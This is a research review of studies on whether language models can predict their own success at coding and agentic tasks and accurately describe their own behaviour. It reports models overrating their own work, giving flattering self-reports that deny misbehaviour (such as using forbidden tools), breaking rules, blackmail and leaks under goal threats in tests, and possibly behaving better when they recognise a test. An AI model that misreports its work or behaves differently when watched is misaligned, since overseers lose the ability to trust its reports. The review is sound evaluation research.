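Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked them to estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that they would solve each one in a single attempt. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". They turned off extended reasoning to keep the models from solving a task before estimating their chance of success.

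Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident and had no higher AUROC. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC seemed to improve, though most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

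How overconfident a model is depends on the tasks as well as the model. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the task descriptions. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a larger effect of difficulty. The Claude model it tested was underconfident by 2.5 points on standard tasks and overconfident by almost 20 on hard ones.

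### Contracts that charge for failure

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If the chance is p, the expected profit from accepting is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above one half. With a penalty of $3, the cutoff would be three quarters, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for factual questions.

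An overconfident agent can follow this rule perfectly and lose money. Suppose that it overstates every chance by 25 percentage points:

| True chance | Stated chance | Decision | Profit it expects | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | Accept | $0.90 | $0.40 |
| 40% | 65% | Accept | $0.30 | −$0.20 |
| 30% | 55% | Accept | $0.10 | −$0.40 |
| 10% | 35% | Decline | $0 | $0 |

The overconfident agent expects to make $1.30 but loses $0.20 on average. An agent with accurate estimates would accept only the first contract and make $0.40 on average. The overconfident agent ranks the four contracts correctly but accepts too many of them.

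Barkan and colleagues built their contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once, so half of all contracts were solvable. If a model accepts a share h of the solvable contracts and f of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is (h − f) ÷ 2. A model that accepts every contract or decides by coin flip therefore makes no profit on average, while one that accepts all the solvable contracts and no others averages $0.50.

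After each accepted contract, the model was told whether it had succeeded, and it could see its whole record. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to decline more often and earned much more. Their AUROC improved only slightly, so they had mostly learned to act on differences between tasks that they could already see. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even when they had failed half of their previous tasks.

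Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances. Their best evidence is that each model kept closely to a cutoff, accepting above it and declining below. But the model wrote its percentage and its decision in the same line, which made it easy to match them. The other evidence is weaker. From the cutoffs, the researchers worked out how much each model seemed to value money, and found that every model preferred more to less. At a cutoff q, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so:

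q × value of gaining a dollar = (1 − q) × value of keeping the last dollar

If one of these values is positive, the other must be too. The calculation would have shown a preference for more money in any model with a cutoff between 0% and 100%. The models' cutoffs were above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion, but the models' prompt also included an instruction to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

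### During and after longer tasks

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They could use up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and stated their chance of success after each one. Most models' predictions did not improve as they learned more about the problem, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Models that used extended reasoning predicted their success no better than the others.

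*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. The first estimator made its prediction before the work began, and could read the code but not run it. The second reviewed the finished changes. The third did the same, but was told to look for bugs first. The table gives each estimator's average prediction, with its AUROC in brackets.

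| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

For all three models, the prediction made before any work had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary review, although the reviewer had access to the solution. The difference may be due to chance. GPT's 95% intervals overlapped, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer more confident. In one case, the early estimate of success was 45% because the task depended on an exact setting name that the agent couldn't look up. The reviewer was given a tidy change and estimated 82%, but the change failed.

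Each model would have scored better by predicting its own overall success rate for every task. That would have given Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Their best actual scores across the table's three conditions were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively.

Estimates of success made partway through the work fell as it progressed. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, and Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Barkan and colleagues had found that Sonnet models became more confident, but those models were reporting on their own work as they did it, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of trouble in unfinished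 work. The tasks and model versions also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

### What looking for bugs changes

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average predicted chance of success by 12 to 15 percentage points. Sometimes the reviewer found a real fault. For example, one change to a library website was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later step would still drop the identifier and put the chance at 25%. The change failed.

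For GPT, though, the bug-finding prompt lowered the reviewer's confidence almost equally on correct solutions (11 points) and incorrect ones (12 points), and the reviewer's AUROC did not improve. Kaddour and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert the ordinary reviewer's confidence into a success rate. This reduced the calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

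Rescaling doesn't make the failures easier to pick out, though. With only 100 tasks, even accurate predictions would usually miss by a few points by chance, so the researchers probably fitted the curve at least partly to the tasks they scored it on.

For the other two models, confidence fell further on incorrect solutions than on correct ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, and 16 versus 8 for Claude). Neither difference was statistically significant, but if they are real, looking for bugs gave these models information that rescaling their confidence scores could not.

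### Tasks that nobody could complete

Some tasks are impossible for any agent, for instance because a file is missing. Recognising this requires understanding the task rather than one's own limits, but agents that miss it also waste effort. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that running an impossible task until it failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. Agents also tend to notice late that they will run out of budget. In *BAGEN* (2026), on attempts that would run out, models that had used 60% of their budget still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish.

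Even an agent that notices the problem may not act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested an agent running on GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks with missing prerequisites, conflicting instructions or hidden obstacles. In one, it had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it declined in the required way, for the right reason and without inventing a result in only 26 of them. Part of this gap comes from the strict scoring, which also failed the agent when it explained the problem but skipped the formal step for giving up.

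Rewarding agents only for declining can reduce the number of possible tasks they complete. Chen and colleagues searched for changes to the software around the model that would make it decline impossible tasks more often. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, the changes they selected didn't improve its handling of impossible tasks, and the number of possible tasks it completed fell from 19 to 9 out of 32.

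### Knowing the task or knowing oneself

A model might predict its successes well just by recognising hard tasks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built a predictor that never asks the model anything. It estimates a task's difficulty, d, from features such as the problem statement and the code, and an agent's general ability, a, from its results on other tasks. Then:

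chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

An agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance of completing a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of completing one of difficulty 2. For a weaker agent with ability −1, the chances are 27% and 5%. Both agents are more likely to complete the easier task. Someone who can judge difficulty but knows nothing about a particular model can therefore predict its successes with a good AUROC. To be roughly calibrated as well, they need only the model's overall success rate.

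*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 0.786 using only the problem statement. These figures aren't directly comparable with a model's AUROC for its own predictions, because they cover many agents at once and part of the score comes from distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. They do show how well an outside predictor can perform before an attempt begins.

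Differences in task difficulty can also make predictions made during the work look more accurate than they are. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe two tasks that one agent tried ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same number. When the researchers compared successful and failed attempts at the same task by the same agent, early warnings from several monitoring systems had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. They estimate that the warnings would need an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping attempts early would start to save resources.

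A model can seem to predict its own success when its confidence only tracks how many steps it has taken. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that failed attempts differ in length from successful ones, so the number of steps so far can predict the outcome as well as a real signal does. In one test, a small Qwen model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.784 over all steps of a set of simulated household tasks, but before the first step its confidence was exactly 50% for every task.

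The contract experiment also can't show self-knowledge. Every contract was a task that either all the models had solved or all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. Someone who could tell easy programming tasks from hard ones could have made the maximum profit without knowing which model would do the work.

To show that it knows something about itself in particular, a model would have to predict which tasks it solves but similar models fail, or the reverse. The number of such tasks depends on the test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 series of programming requests. All ten completed the same 16% of the series, and none completed another 16%. If the agents' failures had been unrelated, fewer than one series would have fallen into either group. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, at least one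 model succeeded and at least one failed on 676 of the 1,140 tasks.

The available comparisons give little evidence that models predict such exceptions. On exam subjects, *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' predictions about their own scores correlated with the results at 0.43, against 0.40 for their predictions about AI agents in general. Other models' actual scores were a much better predictor, at 0.83. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models predict whether their own and each other's answers to questions were correct, and found no consistent advantage for a model judging itself. Both comparisons used questions, though, not long tasks.

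Barkan and colleagues' 676 tasks would allow a direct test on programming. A researcher could check whether each model's predictions fit its own results better than they fit the results of an equally capable model. Each model would need to attempt each task several times, since some successes and failures will be due to luck.

A record of past attempts seems to predict whether a model will succeed better than asking the model does. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models stated their confidence after attempting tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Their stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.72, while a method that looked up earlier attempts reached 0.86. Anyone with the same record could use that method.

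### How people compare

Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their programming tasks, which would have been expensive to collect. They cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues, who asked people and language models to predict how well they would do at answering trivia questions and interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were usually about as accurate as people's, or more accurate. It is unknown whether this holds for programming tasks that take hours.

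In people too, an outsider with a good record to consult can predict performance better than the person doing the task. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, an error called the planning fallacy. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews experiments in which observers predicted later finishing times than the person doing the task, and paid more attention to how similar tasks had gone before. Classmates also predicted a student's exam score more accurately than the student did.

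When language models predict how long they will take, they tend to make the opposite mistake. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found that most forecasts were too long. In an early experiment where models rebuilt computer programs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both tended to forecast about an hour and a half, whatever the program. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, so its forecasts were about four times too long. Claude took 85 minutes, so its forecasts were close on average, but they were hardly more informative than GPT-5.5's about which programs would take longer.

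### Newer models

The same researchers asked models to score their finished programs from 0 to 100, then compared the scores with the results of hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to a program that had passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, usually underrated its work, often by more than 10 points.

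Opus 5's underestimates are a rare exception to the general overconfidence, but they may not reflect better judgement. It passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so almost any cautious estimate would have been too low. It gave itself 86 for each of two programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of their tests. On one very large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70, but one passed 7% of the tests and the other 14.5%. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't say which model got which score.

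Cuadron and Gupta's agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models of autumn 2026. Each agent received 20 requests in a row, built on the code from its earlier requests, and submitted its work when it judged a request complete. The submitted work failed hidden tests on 16% to 34% of requests, depending on the agent. The agents had usually run their own tests first, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

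To test whether the agents could recognise such mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong solutions by each agent and paired each one with a correct solution by the same agent to the same request. All ten models judged all the solutions, including their own, without knowing which agent had written them. Because each request had both a correct and a wrong solution, knowing which requests were hard could not help the models. They were right 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

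The models differed mainly in how readily they approved solutions. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Every model's acceptance rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones. An agent had already checked each wrong solution and considered it finished, so these mistakes were harder to spot than average, but they are the ones that a final review has to catch.

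The agents could correct some of their errors when told that something was wrong. When Cuadron and Gupta told an agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work, the average share of series completed rose from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as reporting only the failure in each of three rounds.

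## Whether models can describe their own behaviour

A coding agent that overrates its work misjudges how well it will perform. Models can also mispredict their own behaviour, such as whether they will give in to a mistaken customer or break a company's rules because a user keeps asking.

Most AI assistants behave alike in many ways, so a model's answers about itself show self-knowledge only if they predict its behaviour better than a description of AI assistants in general would.

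### Why a correct prediction can be generic

One test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, starts with an exam question. If the model answers correctly, the user insists that a different option is right, and the tester records whether the model drops its answer. Repeating this with many questions gives a rate for each school subject. Here are invented rates for two models, with a description that fits both about equally well:

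| Subject | Model A gives in | Model B gives in | "AI assistants in general" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| History | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Law | 50% | 30% | 40% |

If Model A gives the general description as its own, its predictions will have a correlation of 0.87 with its own behaviour and the same correlation with Model B's, so the high figure isn't evidence of self-knowledge. To show self-knowledge, Model A would have to predict that it gives in more often on law than on history. If it predicted its own rates exactly, the correlation would be 1.00 with its own behaviour and only 0.50 with Model B's.

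### Nine tests and fifteen methods

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar made this comparison on a large scale in *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026. Their nine tests measured:

- giving in to pushback on exam questions;
- accuracy on the same exam questions;
- choosing a wrong answer because the marking scheme gives it more points;
- deciding differently about people by age, sex or race;
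- using forbidden tools under pressure;
- lying under pressure;
- as an airline's agent, making changes to bookings that the airline forbids;
- in the same conversations, handing the customer over to a human;
- blackmail, leaks or letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat.

Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and mid-size models. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning, for twelve entries in all. They used fifteen methods to predict how often each model would show the behaviour in each situation. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and measured rates, calculated for each model on each test and then averaged. A method that gave the same number for every situation scored 0. They chose each method's settings on one set of situations and scored its predictions once, on situations they had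 held back.

Even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1, because the measured rates are uncertain. If a model gives 15 right answers in a subject and drops 5 of them, its measured rate is 33%, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation expected from a perfect predictor, and left out cases where noise was larger than the real differences between situations.

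| Who answers, and about whom | What they are given | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst, about the model | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
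| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Nobody; the other models' average behaviour | Their measured rates | 0.53 |

Direct self-report did so badly partly because many models' answers were blanket denials. Llama 3.3's answers, for example, put its rate of giving in to pushback at 0% in every subject. The other models' average rates, which required no answer from Llama, correlated at 0.37 with its behaviour on that test.

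The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of a model's record than the model did. That may be because Sonnet 4 is a better forecaster, so the researchers also had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The records were useful, but no more so to the model they described than to the others. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

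The 0.35 for other models' answers also can't be compared directly with the 0.24, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. When each model's answers are taken separately, which is a fairer test, their average correlation is 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. This suggests that the answers mostly described behaviour the models have in common.

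The question about AI agents in general still described the situation as happening to "you", so a model might have answered by imagining itself in that situation. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without the word "you". On the situations used for choosing settings, the smaller models then scored 0.37 when asked about themselves and 0.38 when asked about AI agents in general.

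In the first set of situations, models' answers seemed to fit their own behaviour better than other models' on exam accuracy (by 0.17) and forbidden tools (by 0.21), but in the set the researchers had held back, these differences were 0.03 and −0.11. The researchers had written down 13 predictions before scoring the held-back set. Nine held, one held partly and three failed, including the one that models' answers would fit their own behaviour better. Another failed prediction was that larger models' direct self-reports would be better than smaller models'. The difference was 0.02, but the margin of error (−0.12 to 0.17) was too wide to rule out an improvement.

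### How much there was to know

A model can't show knowledge of its own peculiarities on a test where it has none. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to it:

specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The table compares this share with how well models predicted behaviour from the exact items.

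| Test | Specific share | Held-back situations | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | about 0.04 | 23 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Overvalued wrong answers | about 0.10 | 23 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Forbidden tools | 0.62 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Handing over to a human | 0.69 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Decisions by age, sex or race | 0.76 | 33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Forbidden booking changes | about 0.97 | 7 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

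All the models found the same exam subjects hard, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would hardly have beaten a good general description at predicting exam accuracy. The tie on that test is therefore almost no evidence against self-knowledge. The tie on decisions about people is much stronger evidence against it, because about three-quarters of the variation was specific to each model and there were 33 situations to predict. However, five of the twelve entries on that test had been excluded because of noise.

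Models did better by 0.20 on both airline tests when asked about themselves. This could easily be chance, because there were only seven situations and both tests used the same conversations. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they had to predict the customer's behaviour as well as their own. The airline tests have some of the highest specific shares, but they don't settle the question.

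After allowing for the other models' average behaviour, answers based on the exact items still had a small correlation (0.12) with the model's behaviour. Most of this came from the tests of decisions about people and of pushback. It could reflect self-knowledge, but a model that reads the items carefully could also notice something about them that the average misses. The specific share is also an upper limit, because a model's behaviour may vary in ways that no model could report.

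### Flattering answers

Models gave different predictions when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar planned this comparison only after seeing the held-back results, but the difference is consistent across the six tests.

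Models' lower predictions about themselves are not always less accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. On the test with overvalued wrong answers, their direct predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Over all nine tests, the average error was about the same for both questions (25 and 27 points). The flattering answers are a problem mainly where models misbehave often.

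In the forbidden-tools test, every model said it would use a forbidden tool 0% of the time in every situation. This was true of GPT-5.5 at both reasoning settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, which never used one in the held-back situations. The other nine entries used one 42% of the time on average. A developer could not have told the two groups apart from their answers.

The wording of the question may also affect the kind of answer a model gives. A model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give exactly 0 when asked what it would do, but it estimates a frequency when asked how often AI assistants do the same thing. People do something similar when they answer "Do you speed?" with the speed limit in mind.

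### Comparing one model with another

All these scores concern which situations bring out a behaviour, not how common it is overall. A model that correctly estimated that it gave in 10% of the time, when most models gave in 40% of the time, would have given its developers accurate information specific to that model. But it would have scored 0 if it had estimated 10% for every subject.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models can describe their own behaviour. The models answered 300 questions, 30 times each, about habits typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Separately, 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to 20 everyday requests. Across the five traits covered by both sets of ratings, the average correlation between the models' ratings and people's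 was 0.09. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with those of AI judges, so the models did differ in ways that could be seen in their replies.

The models' ratings of their own guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with people's ratings, which were more reliable for this trait than for any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, but self-rated wordiness had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 25 models.

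The models' self-ratings were very stable from one run to the next, another case of consistent but inaccurate answers. But when Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the ranking of the models was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements.

### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own habits correctly, so Blandfort and Pawar tried adding such a reward. They fine-tuned four models on records of how often the models answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They then tested predictions of each model's yes-bias on 40 kinds of question that were not in the training set. Yes-bias is how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no".

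| Model | Before training | After, against its new behaviour | After, against its old behaviour | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict their own bias, but the training also changed that bias. After training, Qwen described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The paper uses Llama, whose bias changed most, as its example of a model that partly describes its old behaviour, but the published figures show that Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better.

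The first column fits less well with the rest of the paper. Three of the four models predicted their yes-bias fairly well without any special training. Blandfort and Pawar report that this bias hardly correlates from one model to another, so a general description of AI models should not have helped much. This is the best evidence in the study that ordinary models have some self-knowledge. It would be stronger if they had also reported results for a matching question about AI agents in general.

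The training helped little elsewhere. Gemma's direct self-reports about decisions by age, sex or race improved from 0.00 to 0.41, but partly because its behaviour became more like other models' and so easier to predict. Its self-reports about pushback and exam accuracy did not improve. A narrower kind of training, devised by Felix Binder and colleagues, teaches a model to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word. It raised Llama's accuracy at this task from 46% to 74% but left its direct self-reports almost unchanged, at 0.19 compared with 0.18. Learning to predict one reply evidently didn't teach Llama how it behaves across many situations.

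### Habits that training put there

Other experiments have produced much more accurate self-descriptions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, without ever describing it, and found that the models could describe it when asked. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on Gemma and Qwen models:

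| Behaviour in the training examples | One of the questions afterwards | Replies that matched the training |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing gambles over smaller, certain rewards | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing code with security holes | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" without saying it first | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
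| The same with "spring" | The same | 68% |

A model that described an ordinary assistant would fail here, because it would say that it prefers safety and writes secure code. Bozoukov and colleagues give no figures for the models before training. But when they changed a model's internal activity in the way that training on the other task had, only 10% to 22% of replies counted as accurate self-descriptions, so the effect depends on the particular habit.

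They also found that adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity produced about as many accurate self-descriptions as fine-tuning did. This suggests a simple explanation for the gambling result. If training pushes the model towards everything to do with risk, the model will both choose gambles and answer "risk", without one depending on the other. The self-description would still be accurate and useful to a developer.

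That explanation fits less well with an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey describes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, for example giving light twice as much weight as price when choosing a flat. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their choices. A general push towards one idea can't easily explain how they got a whole set of numbers right.

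Models can also report a habit that nobody intended. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general, a side effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. Over the 12 resulting models and the three originals, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. Both scales run from 0 to 1:

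| Training | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The second row would worry a developer because the trivia models described themselves as nearly harmless after the repair, even though it had reversed less than half of the increase in their measured harm. The untrained models' measured harm was only 0.07. The measure counts the worst of ten replies to each provocative prompt, so it exaggerates how harmful a typical reply would be, but the same measure applies to every model. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have taught the models to call themselves harmful or harmless without inspecting their own behaviour.

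### Stated values and later choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) makes the same distinction in language models, comparing the principles they endorse with what they choose in detailed situations. Stated and revealed preferences sometimes match very closely. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which they preferred in every possible pair from a set of 72 organisations and other entities. In separate queries, they asked the models which of the two a user should donate to. The rank correlation between preferences and advice was 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they liked less.

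The link was weaker in tasks further removed from expressing an opinion. When the models answered reading questions to win money for one of the entities, two did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks with tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in such a task depended on who would receive the donation, so the question isn't settled.

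Recommending a charity is very close to saying which one you prefer, so the high correlations are unsurprising. They may also not be specific to each model, because the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that preferences are generally similar across models. If so, one model's stated preferences might predict another model's advice nearly as well as its own, but Slama and colleagues didn't make that comparison. Models' choices match their statements less closely in games where helping others lowers their own payoff. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own payoff more than their stated preferences implied.

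A model's statement can also influence what it does next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about specific intentions, such as how carefully they would play a card game, and then tested how they acted. Within one conversation, the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.40 on three tasks, about as high as in people. Answers about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy, apparently because the models had been following what they had just written.

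The link did persist for implicit bias, but it was negative (−0.59 within a conversation). Stronger stated intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers.

### Whether both findings can be true

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of test. Betley and colleagues' models had to name one strong habit that set them apart from every ordinary assistant, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to identify the situations in which a weaker tendency would show. A model could accurately describe itself as risk-seeking without being able to say whether it takes more risks with money or with health.

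The size of the differences between models may explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4.1 trained to behave very differently, and the models' self-ratings tracked their behaviour. Contreras compared ordinary models, whose differences came from many small influences, and their self-ratings hardly tracked behaviour. But Plunkett and colleagues' models reported in detail how much weight they gave to different factors in their decisions, so training can also give a model self-knowledge that goes well beyond a one-word description.

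Researchers could test how strong a habit must be before a model can report it. They could train a model to gamble often with money, sometimes with time and never with health, then ask it how often it would gamble in each case and how often a typical AI assistant would. If its answers about itself matched the trained pattern, they could repeat the test with weaker and weaker training, until the habit was no stronger than the natural differences between models.

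One defence of self-reports is that models know more than they report, because developers train them to deny bad behaviour and inner states. Two results give this some support. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that suppressing a Gemma model's tendency to refuse raised the share of artificially inserted "thoughts" it detected from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. On Blandfort and Pawar's forbidden-tools test, some models answered 0% to every direct question. When they were asked instead which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave, the correlation between their answers and their behaviour rose from 0.00 to 0.21.

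But asking about AI agents in general worked about as well on that test, at 0.26, so the information the models had withheld may not have been self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive topics. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, so it never has to identify the sensitive one. The researchers then compare its answers for lists with and without that behaviour. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour.

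A defender of models' self-knowledge can also object to how the questions are asked. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers ask, and that many studies force a choice between two options. This is a fair criticism of any single study, but it has less force against a comparison in which both questions have the same form and only the subject changes. Even then, a better form of question might reveal knowledge that fifteen methods missed.

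The tests may also measure the behaviour inaccurately. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would with a real customer, an accurate prediction of how it would behave with real customers will count as wrong. Blandfort and Pawar say they can't rule this out. It is most plausible for the largest models, several of which never misbehaved on some of the tests.

The defender's most practical reply is that predicting from other models' average behaviour, which scored 0.53, requires those models' results in the same situations. A developer without the resources to test one model may not have them. Even when asking is the only option, though, a question about AI agents in general scored higher (0.28) than one about the model itself (0.24). With the exact items, the general question's predictions were also closer to the true rates on average, at 2 points too low rather than 9.

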